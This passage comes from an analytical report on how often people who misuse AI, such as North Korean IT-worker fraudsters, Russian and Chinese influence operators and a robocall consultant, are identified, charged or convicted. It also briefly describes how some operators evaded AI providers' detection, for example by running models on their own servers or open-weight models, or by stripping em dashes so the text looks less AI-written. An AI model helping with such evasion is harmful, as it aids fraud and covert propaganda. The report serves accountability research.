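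OpenAI was more cautious about who its users were. It couldn't establish their nationality or location and said only that their behaviour matched what others had reported about North Korean schemes. It also thought some were contractors, perhaps including people in Africa, whom the main group had hired to fill in job applications. A person who seems unable to do the job may therefore be a badly paid, untrained freelancer.

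The scheme also worked before chatbots were widely available. Of the prosecutions described below, the two with known starting dates concern operations that began in 2019 and 2021. The workers can also hire cheap human help. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million* (Greig, 2026) reports an FBI warning that North Koreans increasingly get a job and then pay someone in Pakistan, India or Nigeria a fraction of the salary to do the work. AI probably makes the scheme larger and cheaper, but the scheme would continue without it.

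Anthropic and OpenAI both banned the accounts they found. OpenAI pointed out that by using AI throughout, the workers had revealed every stage of their scheme to the company, which could then share what it learned with other firms and the authorities. Neither company has announced any resulting arrests.

### The helpers who went to prison

Christina Chapman of Litchfield Park, Arizona, ran a laptop farm in her home. She helped North Korean workers get jobs at more than 300 American companies, and the scheme brought in over $17 million, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025). She pleaded guilty, and on 24 July 2025 a judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison. WYSU (2025) reported that the workers had also applied unsuccessfully for jobs at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement and another federal agency.

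Chapman's fees came to only about 1 per cent of the money. The judge ordered her to pay $176,850, the amount she had charged the workers, and to forfeit $284,000 that was due to go to them, according to Fortune (2025). She said she hadn't known that a sanctioned country was involved. Whether or not she knew, the scheme harmed the 68 Americans whose stolen identities it used. Some ended up with false tax debts, and one couldn't get unemployment benefits because a worker was using that person's Social Security number, another Fortune article reported.

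Kejia Wang of New Jersey travelled to China twice in 2023 to discuss the remote IT worker scheme with people there, including a former classmate he knew to be North Korean. He then managed at least five helpers in the United States, who kept hundreds of company laptops in their homes. He was sentenced to 108 months in prison in April 2026, and Zhenxing Wang, one of the helpers, to 92 months, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. The scheme earned North Korea more than $5 million and cost the employers at least $3 million in legal fees, network repairs and other damage.

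The table includes the main American prosecutions. A dash means that no figure is confirmed.

| Case | Helpers | Defendants abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Chapman, Arizona | Christina Chapman: 102 months | – |
| The Wangs, New Jersey | Kejia Wang: 108 months; Zhenxing Wang: 92 months | Eight at large |
| Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong, Maryland | 15 months for letting someone in China work under his identity | – |
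| Guilty pleas of November 2025 | Five men convicted | – |
| St Louis indictment, December 2024 | None | 14 North Koreans at large |
| Ohio indictment, October 2026 | Michael Bostelle and Juan Pena: arrested | Ten in China |

Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, was one of the five men who pleaded guilty in November 2025. Prosecutors had charged him in May 2024, at the same time as Chapman, according to *Arizona woman sentenced for aiding North Korea in U.S. IT job fraud* (Paganini, 2025). Polish police arrested him, and Poland extradited him to the United States. American courts can try a helper who lives abroad if he lives in or visits a country that will extradite him.

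### The cases of October 2026

Bostelle, from Pennsylvania, and Pena, from Texas, allegedly hosted laptops and helped workers obtain false documents. Prosecutors say the scheme took about $3 million from some 70 companies. The charges against both men are unproven. Press accounts differ on the nationality of their ten co-defendants in China. Volz describes all of them as North Koreans, while Greig reports that the indictment covers both Chinese and North Korean nationals. The names of two more defendants remain secret.

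In September, FBI agents had also searched more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas and seized 187 laptops and other devices. The Justice Department would not tell Greig whether the two arrests were connected to those searches.

The raids took away equipment that workers were using, but the workers can look for new helpers. The security firm CrowdStrike, which assisted the FBI, found an average of two new laptop farms a day in September, according to Volz. iTnews' *US raids 40 laptop farms for North Korean IT workers* reported that researchers expected the disruption to be short-lived.

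Recruiters also target people who need money, and may claim to be Ukrainians displaced by the war or Chinese professionals who need a temporary presence in the United States. They now pay Americans to attend interviews, take drug tests and give fingerprints in a worker's place. Long prison sentences might deter some recruits, but only if they hear about them and realise what they are joining. Those who believe they are helping a refugee are unlikely to connect the request with Chapman's case.

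The US has sanctioned some people whom prosecutors couldn't reach. On 28 October, the Treasury sanctioned two Russians, Ilya Boykov and Vitold Obertas, whom it accuses of handling about $3.5 million each in cryptocurrency for a North Korean shell company. *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings* (Greig, 2026) reports that the Treasury also sanctioned Kim Ki Hyok, who allegedly leads a group of workers in Russia and checks that they meet their earnings targets. The sanctions may hurt the launderers more than Kim, because launderers need other people to accept their money.

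### Facilitators and operators compared

Courts have convicted at least nine helpers in the cases above, and two more are awaiting trial. The three indictments in the table that charge people abroad name 32 such people, if nobody appears twice, and none is known to be in American custody. Some of the 32 are accused of managing workers or moving money rather than doing the work themselves. No North Korean worker in these cases is known to have gone to prison.

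The usual explanation is that punishment falls on whoever the police can reach, and location does seem to be the main obstacle once investigators have a name. Prosecutors have identified the people abroad well enough to charge them, and the State Department offers up to $5 million for information linked to the Wangs' eight missing co-defendants and one suspected worker. The helpers may also be easier to identify, since they sign for parcels in their own homes, and identification is still a problem for the thousands of workers who don't appear in any indictment.

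The pattern is also partly due to policy. The Justice Department's Domestic Enabler Initiative gives priority to pursuing North Korea's helpers in the United States. That makes sense, because a worker abroad can't receive an American laptop without a helper, and helpers are the easiest people involved to arrest. But the number of convicted helpers therefore reflects where investigators chose to look.

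Even helpers within reach of American prosecutors may go unpunished. American agents searched nearly 30 laptop farms in 2025 and more than 40 in Texas in 2026, far more than the number of helpers known to have faced charges. The Ohio indictment describes at length an American who allegedly ran a shell company for the scheme and recruited Bostelle, but prosecutors didn't charge him or explain why. Four other Americans shared nearly $700,000 with the Wangs, and the department didn't say in its announcement what happened to them. Some helpers may have cooperated with investigators, and some may not have known whom they were helping.

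The government has recovered less than a tenth of what the scheme earned. The judge ordered the Wangs to forfeit $600,000, and the government had collected $400,000 of that by April 2026. Agents also seized 29 bank accounts in the same investigation, but these held only tens of thousands of dollars.

### How many court cases mention AI

As far as public accounts show, none of the helpers was convicted for misusing AI. Prosecutors could prove their reported offences, such as hosting computers, lending identities and moving money, without showing that a worker had used a chatbot. The Justice Department's announcement about the Wangs mentions AI only because one of the employers was a defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. A worker abroad stole files from the contractor, including export-controlled technical data.

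American officials say that North Koreans use AI to get hired, and reports by Anthropic and OpenAI support this. But nobody has publicly connected an account that either company banned to a defendant in these cases. Chapman's conviction is therefore evidence of how courts treat people who help North Korean workers, but it shouldn't be counted as a conviction for AI misuse.

The laptops from Texas could change this. If a worker used ChatGPT or Claude through one of them, investigators may find traces of that use, along with the name of the employee he was pretending to be.

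## Covert influence campaigns

North Korean IT workers lie to get a salary, which courts can treat as fraud. People who run covert influence campaigns also pretend to be someone else, but mostly to change their readers' opinions, not to get money from them. Lying about politics often isn't a crime, so prosecutors look for an offence in how the operators paid for their websites, copied a newspaper's name or hid their work for a foreign state. Many operators are also out of reach of American police.

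### How investigators expose a campaign

An AI provider can sometimes match a user's chats to posts on social media. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Rybar, a Russian network with a large following on the messaging app Telegram, who got ChatGPT to write seven posts from one prompt. Investigators found six of them on X, each under a different account with no declared connection to Rybar. To an outsider, the posts would have looked like the similar opinions of six people, but OpenAI could trace them all to the same prompt.

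Other clues are available to anyone. Facebook shows which countries some pages' managers are in, and one page that posed as an Argentine news outlet had managers in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan. In another campaign, African news sites published articles by a "Dr Manuel Godsin", supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no trace of him in the university's library or Norway's research database, and his photograph matched one on a St Petersburg law student's profile. The operator had asked ChatGPT to avoid em dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing. A Ghanaian site published one article with the dashes deleted, which left a sentence garbled.

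Such clues may suggest a country but seldom identify who was responsible. Governments can learn more from their intelligence services and from the records of companies that sell web addresses.

### What can follow, and on what legal basis

| Measure | Who takes it | Legal basis | Effect on the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account ban | The AI provider | Its terms of use | Needs a new account or another model |
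| Removal from a social network | The platform | Its rules against fake accounts | Loses the followers of those accounts |
| Domain seizure | Prosecutors, with a judge's warrant | Probable cause to believe that someone used the web address in a crime, such as money laundering | Needs a new address |
| Sanctions | A government or the EU | An official finding that the target meets set criteria; no trial | Loses access to property and business in that jurisdiction |
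| Indictment | A grand jury | Probable cause to believe that the person committed a crime, such as acting as an unregistered foreign agent | Risks arrest when travelling |

The Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign government to register with the Justice Department. It punishes them for hiding whom they work for, even if everything they publish is true. *Justice Dept. Disrupts Russian Influence Campaign, Indicts Russian Nationals* (Pompilio, 2024) reports that the department announced an indictment of Russian nationals on 4 September 2024. Prosecutors accused the two defendants, who worked for the Russian state broadcaster RT, of conspiring to break the registration law and of laundering money to pay a Tennessee company for videos by American commentators. Neither is known to be in custody. The case was mainly about paid human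 commentators, so it shouldn't count as an AI case.

### The Russian bot farm

In July 2024 the US government seized two web addresses and searched 968 X accounts that belonged to a Russian bot farm, software that creates and runs fake people on social media. The Justice Department said a former deputy editor-in-chief of RT led the software's development. An officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, then set up a private organisation, with the Kremlin's approval and funding, whose members used the software.

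The operators used AI to create fake profiles, many of them of supposed Americans. One profile, "Ricardo Abbott" of Minneapolis, posted a video in which Vladimir Putin described parts of Poland, Ukraine and Lithuania as gifts from the Russian forces that drove out the Nazis. In three of the department's four published examples, the operators used the fake profiles to post videos of Putin's own statements.

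A new social media account normally needs an email address, and anyone who controls a web domain can create as many email addresses on it as they like. The operators had bought two domains, mlrtr.com and otanmail.com, from an American provider to create addresses for their fake accounts. The FBI seized both domains, which took away the email system the accounts depended on.

Prosecutors relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most American sanctions, so they didn't have to show that any of the posts was false or illegal. The FSB had allegedly broken the act by using American web addresses, and the payments for those addresses then counted as money laundering.

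The court papers refer to "Individual A", "Individual B" and "FSB Officer 1". The government evidently knew who Individual A was, since it gave his job title. But the department announced no arrests or charges, and none appears to have become public since. X had already suspended many of the bots and voluntarily suspended the rest. It isn't publicly known whether the operators rebuilt the network, and outsiders might not recognise new bots because they would have new names and email addresses.

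### Doppelganger

Doppelganger is a Russian campaign that copies the websites of real news organisations, using addresses such as washingtonpost.pm. In September 2024 the US government seized 32 of its domains. The Justice Department alleges that three Russian companies ran the campaign under the direction of the Kremlin, particularly Sergei Kiriyenko, one of Putin's senior aides. Investigators had obtained the perpetrators' project proposals and notes of strategy meetings.

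The department said the campaign used AI tools to make some of the paid advertisements that drew readers to the fake sites. Lisa Monaco, then the deputy attorney general, also described the false stories as AI-generated. Doppelganger was active in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so AI probably made the campaign cheaper but wasn't essential to it.

Prosecutors could use trademark law because the fake sites carried the registered names of real publications. They also argued that the campaign had used American domains for the benefit of people under sanctions. The Treasury had sanctioned some of those involved in March 2024. This evidently didn't stop the campaign, but it helped make its use of American domains illegal and gave prosecutors another ground for seizing them.

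The Treasury sanctioned ten more people and two organisations on the day of the seizures, as part of a wider response to Russian interference in the election. No arrest appears to have followed, and the campaign resumed. Researchers in Germany found new Doppelganger posts on X before the federal election of February 2025. The FBI needs a sworn statement and a judge's approval to seize a domain, and the operators can buy a new one for a few dollars.

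### Sanctions on the Moscow and Tehran organisations

On 31 December 2024 the United States sanctioned two organisations for trying to influence that year's presidential election. One was the Cognitive Design Production Center, part of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, according to The Iran Primer's *U.S. Sanctions Iranian Organization for Election Interference*. The other was the Center for Geopolitical Expertise in Moscow, whose director, Valery Korovin, was also sanctioned.

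According to the Federal Register notice, officials listed the Iranian organisation under an executive order on foreign interference in elections and under terrorism sanctions. They listed Korovin under an order on Russia's "harmful" foreign activities, simply for leading a sanctioned organisation.

The Treasury accused only the Moscow centre of using AI. It said the centre had used generative AI to write false stories at the direction of the GRU, Russian military intelligence, MeriTalk reported. The centre spread the stories over a large network of imitation news sites so that the sites would seem to confirm one another to readers who compared them. It also manipulated a video to make baseless accusations against a vice-presidential candidate.

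According to the Treasury, the centre kept its AI tools on its own server to avoid hosting companies that might block it. No AI provider therefore had an account it could close to stop the centre generating content on that server. The GRU helped to pay the rent for the flat where the server was kept, according to Security Affairs' *U.S. Treasury sanctions Russian and Iranian entities*.

Korovin also allegedly passed GRU money to helpers in the United States. Like the people who host laptops for North Korean workers, these helpers should be within reach of American police, but no charges against them appear to be public. No arrests are known at either organisation.

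The sanctions don't seem to have stopped the Moscow campaign. Britain sanctioned the same centre in December 2025 and linked it to Storm-1516, a Russian operation that had spread fake videos before the German election earlier that year. Britain also sanctioned Rybar and one of its owners. Two months later, OpenAI reported that Rybar's main Telegram channel still had about 1.4 million subscribers.

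The EU added 12 people and two organisations to its sanctions list in December 2025. One was John Mark Dougan, a former Florida sheriff's deputy who lives in Moscow and whom the EU accuses of running fake news sites for Russia. Researchers say the sites rely on AI to rewrite articles. Dougan has denied working for the Russian government. The EU measure only freezes any assets he has in Europe and bars him from entering, though American police could arrest him if he returned to the US.

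| Operation | AI's alleged part | Main action | Known arrests | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian bot farm | Fake profiles | Two domains seized | None | Unknown |
| Doppelganger | Some advertisements and stories | 32 domains seized | None | Resumed |
| Moscow centre | Stories for fake news sites | US and British sanctions | None | Apparently continued |
| Iranian organisation | None described | US sanctions | None | Unknown |
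| Dougan's alleged sites | Rewritten articles | EU sanctions | None | Unknown |

### Chinese operators whom OpenAI banned

In October 2025 a ChatGPT user connected with Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who became prime minister that month. She had criticised the human rights situation in Inner Mongolia. The plan included emailing complaints to Japanese politicians while posing as foreign residents, and stirring up anger about American tariffs. ChatGPT refused to help.

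Later that month the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The user's colleagues had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI searched for a hashtag from the report and found it on several platforms, next to cartoons of Takaichi. Some carried AI labels, but they didn't appear to come from OpenAI's models. The company banned the account and published its findings, but reported no arrests.

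The refusal may have delayed the operators slightly. According to the user's reports, teams in the same province had tried DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese open-weight models, on their own computers. The user also described a staff of 300 in that province and similar teams elsewhere. OpenAI couldn't verify those claims.

Some of the conduct the user described would be criminal in the United States. Operators allegedly posed as American immigration officials to warn a dissident, and forged county court documents to get a social media account removed. American prosecutors charged 34 Chinese police officers in 2023 over a similar campaign to harass dissidents. None is known to have been arrested, and the user's reports suggest that Chinese police kept using the same methods.

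OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two more groups. The first, which the company called "Data Center Bandwagon", wrote comments and comic strips claiming that AI data centres were raising Americans' electricity bills. Its operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. The second, "Tech and Tariffs", attacked American trade policy and asked for cartoons that showed President Trump but never China's leader, Xi Jinping.

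OpenAI banned both groups, and it's hard to see what other penalty they could have faced. The first group often linked to real news stories about electricity prices, and its main deception was posing as Americans. That breaks a platform's rules, but Chinese prosecutors are unlikely to charge people for work that Chinese officials probably ordered.

### How far the campaigns reached

OpenAI rates many influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (activity that stays within one community on one platform) to 6 (a campaign that triggers a policy response or violence). The researcher Ben Nimmo devised the scale in 2020, before he joined OpenAI. A dash in the table means that OpenAI published no separate rating.

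| Operation | Likely origin | Rating | Evidence of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign against Takaichi | China | – | No more than four views for any of its YouTube videos found |
| Rybar's content farm | Russia | Top of 3 | One post with over 150,000 views |
| Articles by "Manuel Godsin" | Russia | Low 4 | Publication on African news sites |
| Defence of an alleged cult leader in Argentina | Several countries | Low 4 | Publication by regional news outlets |
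| Data Center Bandwagon | China | – | Little authentic engagement |
| Tech and Tariffs | China | 1 | Little or no engagement |

The ratings measure how far material spread, not whether it changed anyone's mind. The Argentine campaign reached category 4 because a few local outlets published its articles, although its Facebook pages had only a few hundred followers each. Rybar received a lower rating even though its audience was much larger.

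AI-written text alone doesn't seem to attract readers. Of the six Rybar posts from the same prompt, the most popular came from an account with over 600,000 followers. The least popular got 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. The Chinese police user reported that one unit had made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 got over 300 shares or comments.

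Engagement is a poor measure of harm when the target is one person, because a message can frighten its target even if almost nobody else reads it. Operators spread a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone for a living dissident, Jie Lijian. The Chinese user claimed that some dissidents had posted less or given up altogether because of the harassment, and OpenAI warned against taking those claims lightly.

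OpenAI also has a stake in the debate, because it needs the data centres that the first group criticised. Publicity about Chinese trolls could make genuine opponents look suspect. But OpenAI called the debate legitimate and reported no sign that the campaign had spread beyond the campaign's own accounts. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) also noted that the campaigns didn't appear to have worked.

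Exposure doesn't reliably end these operations. In May 2024, OpenAI linked the Chinese campaign Spamouflage to a website that published dissidents' personal details. The user it later banned attributed what seems to be the same site to Chinese police teams. An X account in the tariff campaign also posted images that another Chinese operation, exposed in October 2025, had already used. OpenAI did not consider this enough to prove a connection, since anyone can copy an image.

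### Steve Kramer's cloned Biden call

Steve Kramer, an American political consultant, was much easier to find and bring to trial. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a call in a voice like President Biden's, telling them to save their vote for November. Kramer had paid a New Orleans magician $150 to make the recording, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The cloned voice was central to the deception, though a good impressionist could have imitated Biden without AI.

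Investigators traced the calls through phone companies to a Texas business within about two weeks. In February the magician told NBC News that Kramer had hired him, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). Kramer then admitted it. In January, ElevenLabs, whose software reportedly cloned the voice, had suspended the account behind the recording. But the account details would have led first to the magician, not to Kramer, who ordered the call.

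In May 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services, proposed fining Kramer $6 million for "spoofing", the faking of a caller's number (FCC, 2024). The calls had appeared to come from a prominent local Democrat. The FCC confirmed the fine that September and gave Kramer 30 days to pay before it would refer the matter to the Justice Department, according to Nextgov's *Mastermind behind Biden AI robocalls fined $6M by FCC* (2024).

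State prosecutors charged him with 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate. A jury acquitted him of all 22 charges in June 2025. He testified that he had meant the call as a warning about AI. He also argued that the voter suppression law didn't apply, because the primary was a meaningless straw poll. The national Democratic Party hadn't approved its date, and Biden wasn't on the ballot.

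Jurors didn't have to give reasons, so it's unclear which argument persuaded them. The warning defence seems weaker, because deceiving voters to make a point is still deceiving them. The straw-poll argument is better, but Biden won the primary on write-in votes, and the party later seated the state's delegates.

The League of Women Voters and three voters had already sued Kramer in federal court in March 2024. He never appeared, and on 21 November 2025 the judge ruled against him by default, ordered him to pay each voter $7,500 and banned him from repeating the conduct anywhere in the country. A default judgment is weaker evidence than a verdict after a trial, because nobody contests the plaintiffs' account. Kramer told Insurance Journal that he hadn't responded because a jury had already acquitted him, but an acquittal doesn't settle a civil claim, which requires less proof.

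Kramer said he wouldn't pay the voters, and as of December 2025 he had also refused to pay the FCC's fine. The FCC can't collect the fine itself, so the Justice Department would have to sue him for it. There appears to be no public record of such a lawsuit, or of any payment since December 2025.

In June 2026 the Supreme Court found the FCC's system of fines lawful (Birle, 2026, *Supreme Court upholds FCC's ability to penalize AT&T and Verizon*). That makes it harder for Kramer to challenge the system itself if the government sues. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, agreed to pay $1 million.

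### American enforcement since 2025

In 2025 the Trump administration closed or cut back several offices that tracked foreign influence campaigns:

- Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency put staff who worked on election disinformation on leave that month.
- Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the State Department's office against foreign information manipulation in April.
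- Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced in August that she would cut back the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which had coordinated the intelligence agencies' work on the subject.

Bondi also told prosecutors to bring criminal charges under the foreign-agent laws only for conduct resembling traditional espionage. This limit may matter as much as the closures, because secretly paying commentators, as the two RT employees allegedly did, doesn't look much like traditional espionage. Prosecutors can still use money laundering, sanctions and trademark law.

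Officials defended the changes partly by accusing the offices of helping to censor Americans. That concern is reasonable when the government asks a platform to remove posts, since some will come from real citizens who agree with a foreign campaign. It's a much weaker objection to the 2024 seizures, because judges approved the warrants and the alleged offences involved payments, sanctions and copied trademarks.

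The Justice Department doesn't appear to have announced a comparable seizure over AI-assisted propaganda since the closures, though it has continued to act against Chinese state hackers. The closures may not be the only reason, since both seizures took place in a presidential election year, when investigators had more reason to look for foreign interference. Some investigations may also still be secret.

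The FCC may also relax its limits on political robocalls, including those with AI-generated voices. In October 2026 it was considering a conservative group's request to do so before the November midterm elections, according to Scripps News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026). Looser limits wouldn't necessarily permit what Kramer did, because faking the caller's number is a separate violation.

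With fewer government investigators looking for influence campaigns, the American public depends more on what companies choose to publish. OpenAI found the data-centre campaign because the operators were using ChatGPT. If they switch to an open-weight model, someone else will have to detect the campaign from its posts.

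## How many perpetrators were identified, charged and convicted

No government, company or research group appears to publish a regular count of what happens to people who misuse AI. Public sources mostly count other things, such as news stories, closed accounts, reports to the police or judges' opinions.

### What the existing records leave out

Two public collections gather news stories about harm involving AI, and both cover the Florida State University shooting. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1487* (2026) has fields for the AI developer, the people harmed, the date and the number of press reports. Phoenix Ikner's not guilty plea appears only in the written description, so researchers can't filter cases by outcome. Software chose some of the entry's categories, and it labelled AI as the main cause of the shooting and the intent as "unintentional". Someone searching those categories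 for deliberate misuse by people would miss the case.

The dates in the entry suggest that legal action prompts the editors to add a case to the database. They created the entry on 13 May 2026, more than a year after the shooting but three days after the date they give for a federal lawsuit against OpenAI. They created the entry for James Strahler, who harassed women with sexual deepfakes, four days after he pleaded guilty (*インシデント 1448*, 2026, in the Japanese version). The plea is again recorded in the free text.

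The second collection, the OECD's monitor, gathers and classifies news automatically. Its entry *ChatGPT Used to Plan and Execute Florida State University Shooting* has categories for the type of harm, the industry and the AI system's task, but none for a charge or verdict. The AI-generated summary presents Ikner's guilt as fact, although his trial is set for June 2027.

AI providers know about misuse that never reaches the news, but their reports usually don't cover what happens after the ban. In its February 2026 report, for instance, OpenAI described a dating scam aimed at Indonesian men that likely defrauded hundreds of victims a month, according to Reuters. OpenAI explained how the scam worked and said it had closed the accounts, but did not say who ran it.

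The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, says that AI-enabled scams, blackmail and fake intimate images are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are is "limited". Without knowing how many of these crimes occur, nobody can calculate the share that courts punish.

NBC News' *The AI child exploitation crisis is here* identified 36 American criminal cases from the previous three years that involved or mentioned AI-made child abuse images. More than half were still active, so at most 17 had closed, and all of those had ended in a guilty verdict. The conviction rate will probably fall as more cases close, because defendants who plead guilty finish sooner than those who contest the charges, as Steven Anderegg has.

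*Visible to the Court* (2026) is much broader, covering 559 federal court opinions from 2006 to 2026 in which AI plays a role. Its categories include "harmful conduct", intellectual property and data protection. About 13 per cent of the relevant opinions involved generative AI. The dataset can't provide a conviction rate, because many criminal cases end in a guilty plea without a published opinion.

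### A count of 71 cases

The table below counts the cases described in earlier sections. Each crime, campaign or network counts once, however many people took part, and appears under the furthest stage any participant is known to have reached.

| Kind of misuse | Nobody publicly identified | Identified, no arrest or charge known | Sanctioned or sued | Arrested, detained or charged | Convicted | Died or acquitted | Total |
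|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and threats | 0 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 19 |
| Sexual images | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 12 |
| Fraud | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Criminal hacking | 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| State-backed hacking and North Korean workers | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Influence operations | 7 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| All | 25 | 4 | 4 | 21 | 13 | 4 | 71 |

This report leaves out some well-known cases. It excludes Jonathan Rinderknecht's arson conviction because his use of ChatGPT was probably incidental, and David McKeown's 135-year sentence because nobody proved that he had made AI images. It also excludes the Americans who hosted laptops for North Korean workers, because no court connected them to a chatbot, and the case against the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI's conference room, because it fits none of the six kinds.

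A penalty counts only if it was for conduct in which the person used AI. Rybar is therefore in the first column, even though Britain sanctioned it before OpenAI described Rybar's use of ChatGPT. The Russian bot farm is also in that column because the Justice Department didn't name the people behind it. The five state-affiliated groups that OpenAI and Microsoft banned in 2024 count as five cases, but the two companies' reports on North Korean job applicants count as one because they may describe the same people.

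No case has "charged but out of reach" as its highest stage because, although American prosecutors have indicted many foreign hackers, nobody has publicly tied those indictments to the AI misuse counted here. For example, the 14 North Koreans in the St Louis indictment may or may not have used Claude.

Eight of the 13 convictions are for crimes involving sexual images. In some of these, such as David Ogden's, the AI images were a small part of the crime. The 59 cases that did not involve sexual images led to the other five convictions, those of Jaswant Singh Chail, the Omaha bank robber Deron Lewis-Payne, Darren Zhou, the streaming fraudster Michael Smith and the ransomware writer Ryuki Hayashi.

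Courts have convicted at least one person in 13 of the 14 cases that reached a verdict or plea. The exception is Steve Kramer, who was acquitted over the fake Biden call. This high rate is only weak evidence that perpetrators are held to account, because 21 other cases have no known outcome beyond an arrest, detention or charge, and prosecutors tend to bring the cases they expect to win.

### Why one combined rate would mislead

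The next table groups the same cases by how the public learned of them. Its columns are cumulative, so a convicted person is also counted as identified and arrested.

| How the case became public | Cases | Someone identified | Someone arrested, detained or charged | Someone convicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through police, courts or other authorities | 47 | 45 | 35 | 13 |
| Through a report or lawsuit by a provider or security firm | 24 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
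| Both groups together | 71 | 46 | 35 | 13 |

The conviction rate is 28 per cent in the first group and zero in the second, so the combined rate of 18 per cent does not describe either group.

As expected, all but two cases in the first group have identified suspects, because police usually announce a case when they have arrested someone. The exceptions are the bot farm and the Arup video call, which the authorities made public without naming a suspect.

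In the second group, perpetrators are anonymous largely because the companies chose not to name them. Anthropic identified two students among the Changsha hackers but didn't publish their names. That's sensible, because a company can be wrong and the student has no trial in which to answer. But because companies withhold names, "nobody identified" in this group may only mean that nobody outside the company knows who the perpetrators are. The only case with published names is Storm-2139, where Microsoft needed defendants for its lawsuit.

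Five of the 47 cases began with an alert from OpenAI or Anthropic but became public through the police response. These are the cases of the Brazilian farmer, Zhou, the Claude user "Carli", and the men in Israel and South Korea. Grouping them by who noticed them first would raise the company total to 29 cases, with six identified perpetrators and one conviction. But it would also make the companies' record look better than it is, because an alert that leads to an arrest is much more likely to make the news than one that police close after a visit.

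The combined rate also depends on how many cases come from each kind of source. If each of the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse counted as a case, the total would be about 900 and the conviction rate would drop from 18 per cent to about 1.4 per cent, even though no offender's outcome would have changed.

Searching more crime news would instead raise the rate of arrests and charges, because it would add cases like these, in which suspects are already known. Futurism describes the second and third people charged under the Take It Down Act, one of whom allegedly posted deepfake pornography that had nearly a million views. Star Tribune's *AI-generated images depicting child sexual abuse* reports the indictment of William Haslach, a school recess monitor in Minnesota accused of turning photographs of pupils into abuse images. Spanish police arrested six people over an investment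 scam that used AI-made celebrity advertisements, according to Bloomberg Government's *Rising AI-Related Sophisticated Crimes May Invite More DOJ Focus*.

The comparison between kinds of misuse has the same weakness. All ten cases of state-backed hacking and North Korean job fraud came from companies, and all 12 sexual image cases came from police, courts or a school. The different sources therefore partly explain the different outcomes. The type of crime probably matters too, because possession of child abuse images is easier to prove than espionage and the suspects are easier to arrest, but the table doesn't show how much each factor contributes.

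### Bans and government requests at Anthropic

Comparing account bans with government data requests can also be misleading. Between July and December 2025, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts and received 22 government requests for conversations or account data, covering 63 accounts. It provided data in response to nine of the requests. That's about one request for every 66,000 bans, and one answered request for every 161,000.

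The banned accounts and the accounts covered by requests may hardly overlap, so these figures don't show that only one banned user in 161,000 faces prosecution. Many bans are for things like using Claude from an unsupported country, which police will not investigate, and a request can concern a victim or a customer whom Anthropic never banned.

Police requests to providers are also a poor measure of prosecutions. Police may clear a suspect after looking at his records, or build a case without asking the provider for anything, as they did in the Omaha robbery.

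Anthropic can also report users to the authorities without a request. It reported 5,005 pieces of content to NCMEC in the same half-year, and one of those reports could have led to an arrest without a later demand for records. US national security requests are also missing, because the company publishes them a year late and only as a range.

Government requests about an account can also come months after the ban. A detective who learns of a fraud in November may ask in March about an account that Anthropic closed in August. Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 and received no government requests in that period, but these figures don't show how many of those users will eventually be prosecuted.

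The ratio of requests to bans can change even if the police do nothing differently. Bans rose to 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, so requests would have had to rise from 22 to about 173 to keep the ratio level. If Anthropic closed a huge batch of spam accounts, the ratio would drop and enforcement would seem to have fallen sharply.

OpenAI received nearly 14 times as many such requests in that half-year, but a similar calculation isn't possible because it had published no comparable total of bans as of June 2026.

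The Anthropic figures do support the narrower conclusion that, during those six months, police used ordinary legal demands to examine almost none of the accounts the company was closing.

### How often ordinary online crime leads to an arrest

Arrests for online crime were rare well before ChatGPT. *To Catch a Hacker*, a 2018 report by Eoyang, Peters and colleagues for the think tank Third Way, estimated that about 0.31 per cent of cybercrime incidents reported to the FBI led to an arrest. By comparison, American police cleared about 18 per cent of property crimes and 46 per cent of violent crimes in 2016, usually by arresting and charging somebody.

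They had to assemble the arrest figure from separate sources. State and local agencies reported 581 arrests for hacking in 2016, and the Secret Service reported 251 for cybercrime. The FBI had stopped publishing its own figure, so they assumed it was similar to the 105 arrests in 2014 and 49 in 2015. They put the total at between 871 and 927, then divided it by the 298,728 complaints that the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received that year. (The components add up to between 881 and 937, but the difference is too small to matter.) Since perhaps one victim in six reports the crime, they suggested a true arrest rate of about 0.05 per cent.

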